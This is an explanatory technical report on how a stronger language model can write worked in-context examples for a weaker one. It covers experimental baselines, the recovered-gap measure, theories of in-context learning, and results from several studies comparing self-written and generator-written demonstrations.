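# Using a stronger model to write in-context examples for a weaker model

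## What it means for one model to write examples for another

A large language model continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next. After training, a user steers the model mainly through the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Including a few solved examples of a task in the prompt often steers it well. People used to write these examples by hand, but a stronger model can now write them for a smaller, cheaper model, which reads them and answers a new question. This report calls the model that writes the examples the generator and the model that reads them the target. Many papers call them the teacher and the student.

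The usual reason to have a stronger model write examples for a weaker one is to save money. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong Anthropic model, on a few hundred practice tasks and stored the records. OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then did the remaining tasks with relevant records in its prompt. Another reason is to save experts' time. In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that good worked examples in medicine otherwise take physicians' time. It takes some care to establish whether the cheaper model gets better at the task this way, and in what sense.

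### One prompt, with and without demonstrations

Here is a small prompt with no examples in it.

```
Solve the problem.

Problem: Eggs come in boxes of 12. A cook needs 40 eggs.
How many boxes must the cook buy?
Solution:
```

And here is the same prompt with two.

```
Solve the problem.

Problem: A van seats 8 people. How many vans do 18 people need?
Solution: 18 / 8 = 2.25. Two vans leave 2 people behind,
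so round up. Answer: 3

Problem: A shelf holds 15 jars. How many shelves do 65 jars need?
Solution: 65 / 15 = 4.33. Four shelves leave 5 jars over,
so round up. Answer: 5

Problem: Eggs come in boxes of 12. A cook needs 40 eggs.
How many boxes must the cook buy?
Solution:
```

A weak model might answer 3.33 or 3 to the bare prompt and 4 to the longer one. (Current models hardly need help with the egg problem, which is used here because it is short.) The weights are the same in both runs, and without the van and jar examples the model answers as it did before. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-3, called this in-context learning: a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Their other terms are also still in use. Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction and no examples, and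 few-shot prompting gives several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Each solved example is a demonstration, and the short working between its question and its answer is a rationale.

In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the target's answer to a new question $x$ is

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{argmax}_{y}\; P(y \mid e_1, \dots, e_K, x, \theta), \qquad e_i = (x_i, \pi_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and each demonstration $e_i$ holds a question, a rationale $\pi_i$ and an answer. A generator can change the $e_i$ and nothing else.

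### What a generator can supply

Demonstrations with rationales, like the ones about the vans and the jars, are the classic examples for one model to write for another. Zhao and colleagues use "in-context teaching" to mean that a teacher writes the rationales and a student then has to reason about questions that come without them.

A generator can also write questions without solutions, such as ten more packing problems. These unlabelled inputs show a struggling model what sort of problem is coming, and they contain no answer that could be wrong. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (Liu and Yang, 2026) uses the name "unsupervised ICL" for a prompt that holds only unlabelled inputs, though its own proposal mixes many such inputs with a few labelled ones. The paper contrasts using unlabelled inputs with having a model label them, since those labels carry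 the model's biases and habitual errors. Questions can still mislead, though less obviously, if the generator invents ones that look nothing like the real task.

Then there are reasoning traces, the long working that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce before they answer, with hypotheses, calculations and self-corrections left in. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, put R1's traces into the prompts of other reasoning models. They describe what the target does next as two stages. Given demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and a question $x$, it writes its own trace $z$ and then an answer $y$:

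$$p(y, z \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = p(z \mid x, \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, z, \mathcal{D}).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ appears in both factors, so a demonstration can change how the target reasons and can also affect the final answer directly, for example when the target copies a line from it. A trace can do harm in either way, and Wang and colleagues found that good traces could lower accuracy.

Including reasoning makes examples longer, so fewer fit in a prompt. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, note that one geometry demonstration with its reasoning can be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a dataset of short bank-customer queries. A prompt may hold hundreds or thousands of plain question–answer pairs, but typically at most a few hundred examples with reasoning.

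Some generators write advice instead of examples. In *Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026), the generator solves practice problems, then describes the method it used in short notes, each of which begins by stating when it applies. The target never receives the solved problems. Many agent systems use similar written procedures.

### From a pool of questions to a prompt

Most methods go through the same stages: collect inputs, write answers to them, throw out the bad answers, choose which examples to show for the question at hand, and paste those into the target model's prompt. They differ in the choices made at each stage, and some of these choices greatly affect what an experiment can prove.

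Inputs usually come from an existing dataset. Zhao and colleagues sample question–answer pairs from the training data of the benchmark they test on. The Auto-CoT method, from *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), sorts a pool of questions into clusters and takes a representative question from each so that the demonstrations vary. If there is no pool, a model can write the questions. *Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a model the test question and a description of the task and asks it for new and diverse questions of the same kind.

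When the correct answers are already known, the generator only has to explain them, as Zhao and colleagues have it do. Otherwise it has to solve each problem itself, and the target can't distinguish its wrong solutions from right ones.

Filtering is meant to catch such cases but may miss some. Zhao and colleagues feed each explanation back to the model with its question and drop the explanation if the model does not reach the given answer. This still lets through false explanations that happen to lead to that answer. Ozdayi and Wadhwa have the true answers, so when the generator fails a practice problem, they show it the solution and replace its notes with new ones. A judge model later rejects notes that are duplicates, trivial or tied to a single problem. Without true answers, a filter can do little more than check whether the generator's outputs are consistent with each other, which may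 reveal random errors but not those the generator makes in the same way on every problem of a kind.

Selection can be as simple as using the same five demonstrations every time, as Zhao and colleagues do. Sarukkai and colleagues instead search their store at every step of a task for the records most similar to the current situation. Choosing similar demonstrations carries a risk that Chen and colleagues discuss as the copying effect, in which models tend to copy the answer from a demonstration that closely resembles the test question. Chung and colleagues found that the order in which demonstrations that include reasoning are pasted into the prompt can also change the score.

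### Fine-tuning, and help with the test question

The older way to transfer skill from a strong model to a weak one is distillation by fine-tuning. The strong model produces answers, often with reasoning, and further training adjusts the weak model's weights until it imitates them. In-context examples leave the weights unchanged. This makes the method quick to set up and easy to inspect, since anyone can read the examples and correct a bad one by editing a text file. However, the weak model has to process the examples again on every query, which makes it more expensive to run. In tests by Sarukkai and colleagues on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out chores across apps such as email and calendars, retrieved examples raised the weak model's running cost from 9% to 15% of the strong model's.

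Freezing the weights also makes improvements easier to trace. If the target model improves, the cause is in the prompt, which the experimenter can examine piece by piece.

Writing examples for a model is different from helping it with the test question, though papers sometimes use the same name for both. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) study both in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* In their single-round setting, the generator explains the same question that the target has to answer. For arithmetic problems, they pass on only the first step of the explanation, because the full explanation would reveal the answer. In their multi-round setting, the generator's explanations of other questions go into the target's prompt, and the generator may not help with the test questions that follow. Only the multi-round setting tests whether the explanations help the target with new problems. Zhao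 and colleagues also object that single-round help doesn't test the target's ability to generalise.

The distinction between writing examples for the target and solving its task can blur. Sarukkai and colleagues sample three candidate actions from the target at each step, and in their full system the generator takes over the step when the three disagree. That system succeeded on 66% of AppWorld tasks, but this result includes the generator's own actions. With examples alone, the target succeeded on 55%. Less obviously, a strong generator could pass along the solution through the examples themselves if it wrote them after seeing the test question, as Self-ICL does. It could write a nearly identical question and solve that.

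### What a fair test compares

Suppose a target scores 50% alone and 70% with a generator's examples. The 20 points may have little to do with the generator's strength.

The obvious baseline is the target's zero-shot score, which shows whether the target could do the task just as well without examples. This score is easy to mismeasure. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common evaluation software for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, took the last number in the output as the answer. Models without examples often put their answer inside a LaTeX box, so the software marked correct answers wrong. Demonstrations then seemed to improve arithmetic, when they had mostly made the answers easier for the software to find. If the demonstrations contain step-by-step work, the zero-shot prompt should ask for it too. Otherwise, the test can't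 separate the effect of the examples from the effect of asking the model to reason.

The most important comparison for a stronger generator is between its examples and those the target model writes for itself. If the target's own examples work as well, worked examples may still help, but the generator's extra strength has added nothing. Both sets must use the same questions, as in the comparisons of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, gains from better questions could be mistaken for gains from better explanations.

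Comparing against human-written examples tests whether the gain depends on a model having written the examples, or whether any competent set of solutions would work. Human examples can be a weak baseline, though. Wang and colleagues suspect that the standard human-written demonstrations suited earlier, weaker models and are now worse than what reasoning models write unprompted.

The last comparison keeps the format of the generator's examples but removes their content. It builds on *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, in which Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The demonstrations still showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout, which accounted for most of their benefit. Cheng and colleagues remove the content in stages, first replacing each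 question with "xxx", then also the worked answer except for the closing "So the answer is", and finally everything. If a prompt full of "xxx" helps as much as the original examples, those examples were helping by fixing the format of the model's answers.

### The recovered gap

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, because the models start from different places. A common remedy is to express the gain as a share of the distance between the two models:

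$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\text{target with examples} - \text{target alone}}{\text{generator alone} - \text{target alone}}$$

With invented numbers for all the conditions above, it works out like this.

| Condition | Score | Recovered gap | Percent of generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 50 | 0% | 56% |
| Target, stripped examples | 56 | 15% | 62% |
| Target, self-written examples | 58 | 20% | 64% |
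| Target, human examples | 60 | 25% | 67% |
| Target, generator's examples | 70 | 50% | 78% |
| Generator alone | 90 | 100% | 100% |

The generator's examples close 50% of the gap, (70 − 50) / (90 − 50). Self-written examples close 20%, so who wrote the examples accounts for at most 30 of those 50 percentage points.

Some papers instead report the measure in the right-hand column, which is the target's score as a percentage of the generator's. This measure can make examples look more effective than they are, because it already gives the target 56% without any examples. If a target scores 85 with or without examples and the generator scores 90, the target reaches 94% of the generator's score but has recovered none of the gap. On AppWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues report that examples alone brought the target to 67% of teacher accuracy. The target started at 28% success and the generator was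 at 83%, so the target recovered about 49% of the gap.

The formula derives from the "performance gap recovered" measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which a weak model supervised a strong one through fine-tuning. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the measure as (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak). This has the same form as the in-context version, but the roles are swapped. In the weak-to-strong version, the floor is the supervisor's score and the ceiling is the learner's own best score after training on true answers. A value of 1 therefore means that the learner reached its own ceiling, whereas in the in-context version it means that the target matched its generator, which is much harder.

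The ratio is reliable only when the gap between the two models is large enough. If the generator scores 52 and the target 50, one point of noise shifts the ratio by 50 percentage points. Ozdayi and Wadhwa therefore chose tasks on which the two models differ significantly. The ratio can exceed 100%, and it is negative when the examples lower the target's score, which is called negative transfer. However, Ozdayi and Wadhwa's table lists 0% recovered on two tasks where the target's accuracy fell by about a point, though the formula gives roughly −4% and −2%.

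### Ability, elicitation, format or error

In the egg question, a target that answers 3 at first and 4 after reading about vans and jars may have learned from the prompt to round up for leftovers, in which case the examples added an ability. It may already have had the idea, and the examples brought it out. Or it may have worked out 4 both times, but the scoring script could only find the number after the word "Answer". If the generator had instead rounded to the nearest whole number and written 2 vans and 4 shelves, a target that gets 4 on its own might read that and answer 3.

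All the experiments on generators and targets bear on when examples teach the target a new task and when they elicit an ability it already has. In 2020, Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. Burns and colleagues could hope for elicitation because their learner was stronger than its supervisor and plausibly knew more. A target that is weaker than its generator may not have the ability to be elicited.

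The effect of format is the easiest to test for, using stripped examples and a scoring script that can parse any reasonable answer. It is much harder to tell whether the examples gave the weaker model a new ability or drew out one it already had. If examples written by the weaker model itself, or questions without answers, produce the same gain, the weaker model already had the ability. If they don't, that is some evidence that the stronger model supplied something new, but a prompt nobody has found yet might have drawn out the same ability.

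Passed-on errors are easy to miss partly because the target's average score can rise while they spread. If one demonstration contains a random slip, the others contradict it, but a systematic error recurs in every demonstration and so looks like the rule. To find a systematic error, an experimenter has to check which questions the target gets wrong with the demonstrations but got right without them, and whether the generator gets them wrong in the same way.

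## What theories of in-context learning predict for a generator and a target

Theories of in-context learning usually describe one model and one prompt, without specifying who wrote the examples. They still apply to a generator and a target because they specify what an example can change in the model that reads it. Examples serve as evidence about which task the model faces in one account, and as a brief, temporary round of training in the main competing account.

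### Examples as evidence about the task

The first theory, from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), is that in-context learning uses an inference the model already makes when it predicts ordinary text. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and to predict such text well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its first sentences. Ordinary documents don't read like a prompt that lists Einstein as German, Gandhi as Indian and Marie Curie with a blank, but the same inference picks out the pattern of names and nationalities, and the model writes "Polish".

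Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an integral over hidden "concepts". Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, use the same formula as a sum over tasks $t$:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_{t} P(y \mid x, t)\; P(t \mid \text{examples})$$

The first factor is how the target answers the new question $x$ when it is doing task $t$. The second is the weight that the examples, and to a small extent $x$ itself, give to that task. On this account, a generator's examples affect only the second factor, so they select among abilities the target already has. They can move weight from "round to the nearest whole number" to "round up", but they can't make the target better at division.

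Xie and colleagues tested this on small models that they trained on artificial text from five known concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from other concepts. That fits the theory, which assumes that the task belongs to the same family as the training tasks. That family can include tasks the model wasn't trained on, though. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models that behave partly like a memoriser of the training tasks and partly like a predictor for the whole distribution those tasks came from. The balance depends on how varied the training data is and how long training runs.

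The examples also have to tell the right task apart from its rivals. Xie and colleagues prove that the right task $\theta^*$ wins as the examples multiply if, for every rival $\theta$, an example of $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) satisfies

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much the two tasks' distributions for token $j$ differ. The terms on the right account for the misleading effect of the prompt's unusual layout, in which unrelated examples follow one another. The sum includes tokens from both the question and the answer, so even questions without answers provide some evidence about the task.

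Correct examples can fail this condition by leaving the task ambiguous. Tong and colleagues give the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris, followed by USA. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, whereas Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". In one of their experiments, which asked for a sport for each country, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model got 16% right with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 56% with eight that made the rule clear. A generator that always picks the most typical cases may therefore write correct examples that help very little.

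### Six right answers and two wrong ones

The packing problems show what the formula implies for a generator's mistakes. Take two rules, rounding up (A, the right one) and rounding to the nearest whole number (B). The examples change the odds between them by multiplication:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

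Suppose the target starts with equal odds on rules A and B, and assumes that each answer has a one in five chance of being the one the other rule would give. For 18 people in vans of 8, rule A gives 3 and rule B gives 2. An answer of 3 has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 4. An answer of 2 divides them by 4. For 23 people, both rules give 3, so the example leaves the odds unchanged.

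Suppose an error-prone generator writes eight examples on which the rules give different answers, and it gets six right and two wrong. The odds for rounding up are still $4^6 / 4^2 = 256$ to 1, so the two errors hardly matter.

Another generator always rounds to the nearest whole number. Six of its eight problems are like the one with 23 people, where both rules give the same answer, so its answers are right but give no evidence for either rule. The other two are like the one with 18 people, and it gets both wrong. The odds are now $4^2 = 16$ to 1 in favor of the wrong rule. Both generators got six of eight answers right, but doubling the number of examples would raise the odds to 65,536 to 1 for the right rule with the first generator and 256 to 1 for the wrong rule with the second. The target therefore learns systematic errors, while random slips cancel out as long as the generator is right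 more than half the time where the rules differ.

The effect of bad examples also depends on the target's prior. If its prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of rounding up, which is the right rule, the two bad examples reduce them to about 6 to 1, and it takes four to overturn the rule. If the target's assumed error rate is only one answer in twenty, each bad example shifts the odds by a factor of 19 instead of 4, and two are enough. A target with a weak prior about the task and a low assumed error rate for its prompt is the most vulnerable to bad examples.

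Consistent mistakes aren't always harmful, however. Tong and colleagues gave a large Qwen model addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus, but with the true sums as answers. As examples accumulated, the output depended less and less on the false sign. When the signs were wrong in different ways from one example to the next, the dependence grew. Because the answers were right, they could outweigh a consistent false sign. When the answers themselves follow the wrong rule, the target has no correct answers to offset the error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which bounds how much demonstrations reduce ambiguity, assumes that the demonstrations and the new question share one task. The generator that rounds to the nearest whole number breaks that assumption.

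### Where real models depart from Bayes' rule

The order of the examples does not change the calculated odds, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Order does affect real models, and it also affected the toy models of Xie and colleagues, whose accuracy varied by 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples. In some settings the toy models also did better with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the unfamiliar layout of the prompt hurt their predictions at first.

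Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models satisfy the martingale property, which Bayesian reasoning requires. If a Bayesian reasoner fills in missing data from its own predictions and then predicts again, its new predictions must on average equal the old ones, because the filled-in data adds no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some synthetic tests, where their predictions drifted over long runs of data they had generated themselves.

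A strictly Bayesian target would on average gain nothing from examples sampled from its own predictions, so any improvement would have to come from a generator or filter with other information. Real models can do better or worse when given their own examples, so an experimenter has to measure the baseline with self-written examples and can't assume that it equals the zero-shot score.

### Examples as a brief round of training

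Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network: compare a prediction with the right answer, then nudge the weights in the direction that shrinks the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a language model's architecture can imitate this without changing any weights. For a simple linear model $W$ and $N$ examples, one step of gradient descent on the squared error replaces $W$ with

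$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The team built an attention layer whose output matches the result of this step exactly. (Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the standard kind of language model, mixes information from other tokens into the current one.) When they trained small attention-only models on regression problems, the models ended up with nearly the same behaviour.

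The bracket in the formula is the model's error on the example, so an example changes the target more the further its answer is from what the target would have predicted. Easy demonstrations, which the target would have answered correctly anyway, would then take up context without changing anything, and a wrong answer would have the most effect on a target that knew the right one. The Bayesian account predicts instead that a strong prior protects the target from wrong answers.

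Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, carried the idea over to language models. After dropping the softmax, a step that normalises the attention weights, they wrote the output of attention for a query vector $q$ as

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\, q + \sum_i W_V x'_i \,\big((W_K x'_i)^{\top} q\big).$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$ is the output without demonstrations, and each demonstration token $x'_i$ adds a correction. The number in the large brackets is the similarity between that token and the query. The target's own weights ($W_K$ and the weights that produce $q$) determine this similarity.

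This suggests, though Dai and colleagues did not test it, that demonstrations written like the text the target trained on should match its queries better and so have more influence than equally correct ones in an unfamiliar style. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar expectation from research on human memory, under the name "encoding specificity hypothesis". A wrong example in a familiar style would also get extra weight.

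The evidence that language models work this way is mixed. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples, in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On average, the demonstrations corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. But the demonstrations corrected far more answers altogether, so we would expect them to cover most of the fine-tuning corrections anyway. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.9% with fine-tuning and to 92.7% with demonstrations.

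Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raise stronger objections to equating in-context learning with gradient descent. The theoretical work used models trained specifically on sequences of examples, while real models train on ordinary text. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, which LLaMA-7B does not have. In-context learning also depends on the order of examples, which gradient descent over a whole batch ignores. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis. Even for linear regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a faster, second-order method.

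The weaker claim that examples in context act like a change to the model's weights has held up better. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block with examples in its context gives exactly the same output as the block without them but with slightly altered weights. The change is a rank-1 matrix, the product of a column and a row, and a token that leaves the attention output unchanged causes no change to the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other positions and blocks. However, Dherin and colleagues note that any series of additive updates can be written as gradient descent, so being able to write the changes that way means little by itself. It is safe to treat a generator's examples as a temporary change to the target's weights, but these results don't show that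 training on those examples would produce the same change.

### Mistakes inside the worked steps

The odds calculation used only final answers, but a mistake in the demonstrated steps may raise the target's error more. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a very small case, in which an input $x$ leads to an intermediate value $z = \beta^{\top} x$ and then to an answer $y = z + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random. The target is a single layer of linear attention. Adding random noise to the demonstrated answers barely changed the target's error, but adding it to the intermediate values raised the error considerably in both the theorems and simulations.

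The set-up favours this result because $z$ is a noise-free version of $y$, so corrupting it removes the best evidence in the prompt. The noise also averages to zero, so the theorems cover random errors but not a generator that makes the same false step every time.

Cui and colleagues then added wrong solutions to the demonstrations, labelled as wrong and with the mistake explained. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects from 56.5% to 61.2%. Without the explanation, the model scored 57.6% on the puzzle and did slightly worse on date problems than with the ordinary prompt.

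Correct steps can also hurt if the target can't carry them out. Tong and colleagues taught a small Llama model six-digit addition and then asked it to do seven-digit addition. Demonstrations that split the problem into steps the model had mastered helped a lot. Demonstrations whose steps still required seven-digit addition did worse than demonstrations with no steps, and adding more of them made results worse. The comparison somewhat favors the helpful split, because the team had also trained the model on 500,000 samples of it. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, find a related limit in a solvable model of linear regression. Longer reasoning helps when both training and context are rich, but otherwise its benefit levels off or it amplifies errors.

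### Predictions to test

If examples select among a target's existing abilities, stronger generators should bring it smaller and smaller gains. Its score should rise as the examples make the task clearer, then level off at the limit of what the target can do. Giving one target examples from increasingly strong generators, on the same questions, would test this. The limit may be well above the zero-shot score, because demonstrated steps can let a target combine skills it has to do a task it couldn't do in a single step. The prediction is hard to refute because nobody has a list of the tasks in a large model's training data, so a sceptic can attribute any surprising gain to a hidden ability the model already had.

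Theory also gives some reason to expect that a poor match between generator and target hurts performance. With questions and answers held fixed, a strong generator's explanations could help the target less than plainer ones from a model closer to it. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, derive that performance depends on the number of demonstrations and their similarity to the query. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, bound the bias that demonstrations introduce by a constant times the distance between their distribution and that of the test questions. They take this as proof that closer prompts do at least as well, but an upper bound on the bias doesn't show that any bias exists. Both results also concern how well examples match questions, and extending them to how well two models' writing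 styles match is conjecture.

The most precise prediction concerns errors in the demonstrations. If two sets of demonstrations have the same share of wrong answers, the harm they do should depend on whether the errors are scattered or follow a rule. Adding examples should reduce the harm from scattered errors but increase the harm from systematic ones. Systematic errors should cause harm only on questions where the generator's rule gives a different answer from the correct rule.

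## Experiments that change who writes the worked examples

The simplest way to test whether a generator's strength matters is to keep the questions and answers in the prompt fixed and change which model writes the rationales. Zhao and colleagues did this with five models from 2023 and 2024. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but nobody seems to have published an equally complete table of model pairings for newer ones.

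### Five generators and five targets

Each model in turn wrote explanations for a set of questions, given the correct answers and the instruction "Explain how to reach this answer." A filter removed the few explanations that didn't lead to the given answer; 98.3% of GPT-3.5's passed, and 94.2% of Mistral-7B's. Five explained questions then went into each target's prompt. The table shows the percentage of new questions that each target got right, apparently on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from physicians' exams. Each row is a target, and each column is the model that wrote the explanations. Bold marks a target prompted with its own explanations.

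| Target | None (answers only) | Human | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.4 | 27.3 | **30.6** | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **35.5** | 34.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 41.1 | **44.2** | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Phi3-mini | 49.5 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 54.4 | **57.1** | 57.7 |
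| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 | **57.5** |

Four of the five targets did best with their own explanations. The exception is Phi3-mini, which scored 57.7 with GPT-3.5's explanations and 57.1 with its own. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of a score near 50% on MedQA's standard 1,273-question test is about 1.4 points. GPT-3.5 was also not clearly stronger than Phi3-mini here, since its own best score was 57.5.

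Mistral-7B is more informative, because GPT-3.5 was 13 points better at the task. GPT-3.5's explanations raised Mistral-7B's score from 31.8 to 43.1, which closes 44% of the gap to GPT-3.5 if GPT-3.5's score is taken as 57.5. Mistral-7B's own explanations closed 48%. The explanations therefore helped a lot, but having a better model write them made no difference.

Weak generators sometimes hurt strong targets. With Llama2-7B's explanations, GPT-3.5 scored about 6 points lower than with its own, and Phi3-mini scored 8 points lower. But GPT-3.5 reached 56.9 with explanations from Llama2-13B, which never scored above 35.5 itself. That result is less surprising given that every generator started from the correct answer, since justifying a known answer is much easier than finding it. The design therefore removes much of the advantage a strong generator could have.

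The table's score for GPT-3.5 without rationales may be wrong. It is 41.1 here but 52.1 in the same paper's main results for MedQA, although the scores with human and self-written rationales match in both places. GPT-3.5's own rationales raised its score by either 16 points or 5, depending on which number is right.

### A score below guessing

Llama2-7B scored only 18.1% and 18.7% on MedQA with explanations from GPT-3.5 and Phi3-mini, respectively. The questions have four options, so a model that understood nothing and guessed would get about 25%. Scores this far below 25% are very unlikely to be bad luck, and explanations that were too advanced for a small model would not alone account for them. Either the demonstrations pushed Llama2-7B towards wrong options, or many of its outputs contained no answer that the scoring script could read.

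Unreadable answers could easily account for the whole drop. If Llama2-7B's readable answers were 30.6% accurate, matching its score with its own explanations, then 41% unreadable outputs would lower its score to 18.1%. If it was only guessing, 28% would be enough. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many outputs were unreadable, so these two entries are poor evidence about reasoning. A user would still lose the points, but might recover them by changing the answer instructions or the script. Llama2-7B was also close to guessing in every other condition, so it is a bad choice for studying what models can learn from examples.

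### Familiar wording or better explanations

Zhao and colleagues explain the table with psychologist Endel Tulving's encoding specificity hypothesis, which is that people recall something more easily when the circumstances match those in which they learned it. In the simplest case for a language model, a training text contains some context $C$, followed by a question $x$ and its answer $y$. The best prompt for getting $y$ is then $C$ followed by $x$. More loosely, demonstrations should resemble the reasoning in the target's training data. Outsiders can't usually inspect that data, so the researchers use the target's own explanations as a stand-in.

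This implies that a target should do better the closer a generator's explanations are to its own. Zhao and colleagues measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They found a strong linear correlation between closeness and accuracy for every target except Llama2-7B, where the correlation was less clear.

The correlation has several possible causes, though. Each target has at most six authors, so one unusual author can produce most of a correlation, and the human author was unusual. Some human rationales for MedQA open with a stock sentence about consulting Wikipedia, and one for a related dataset is little more than the answer and a textbook reference. Human rationales also varied more in length, which affects ROUGE-L. Two good explanations of the same answer will also mention the same facts, so overlap partly measures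 quality.

The paper uses Teach-Back to try to change the similarity directly. The target explains 500 spare questions, and the generator is fine-tuned on those explanations before it writes any demonstrations.

Phi3-mini scored 54.4% with demonstrations from the original Mistral-7B and 57.1% with its own. After Mistral-7B was tuned with Teach-Back, its demonstrations raised Phi3-mini's score to 59.3%. GPT-3.5 also scored about 4 points higher with explanations from the tuned Mistral-7B than with its own.

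These gains are evidence that a generator can adapt to its target, but they don't isolate the effect of wording. Phi3-mini and GPT-3.5 were both better at medicine than Mistral-7B, so training on their explanations could have made it better at medicine as well as improving its style. A cleaner control would train the generator on equally good explanations from a third model. The size of the gains is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because if resemblance to the target's own explanations were all that mattered, imitations should not outperform those explanations.

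Other evidence also suggests that the medical content of the rationales mattered less than one would expect. Explanations of wrong answers worked almost as well as explanations of right ones. Some self-explanations in the paper's appendix also appear under the wrong questions. For example, an explanation about antibiotics in pregnancy follows a question about a marathon runner's rib pain. This may be a mistake in preparing the appendix, but if the prompts contained the same mix-up, the examples can't have helped by teaching medicine.

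### The same swap with newer models

Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with two pairs of models and much longer prompts, with up to 128 demonstrations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B solutions written by Qwen2.5-14B or by Llama-3.1-8B itself, and gave Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, solutions written by Qwen3-14B or by Qwen3-8B itself. Both 8B models did better with their own solutions, even with some sets that contained wrong final answers. Chung and colleagues propose that demonstrations help most when they are within a model's "zone of understandable reasoning", meaning that the model can follow the steps.

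In the Llama experiment, the generator was both larger and from another family, so the result mixes the effects of the two changes. The researchers also kept only its correct solutions, so the two sets of examples may have covered different questions. The Qwen3 experiment avoided both problems by using models from the same family and taking the first solution to each question, whether or not it was right. But the generator was only slightly stronger. With 128 of the dataset's own solutions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B got 73% of geometry problems right and Qwen3-8B got 67%. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the generator is much stronger.

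The advantage of self-written solutions over the dataset's solutions is smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B. Chung and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models handle unfamiliar reasoning better. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes that better examples could fix, which would shrink any advantage.

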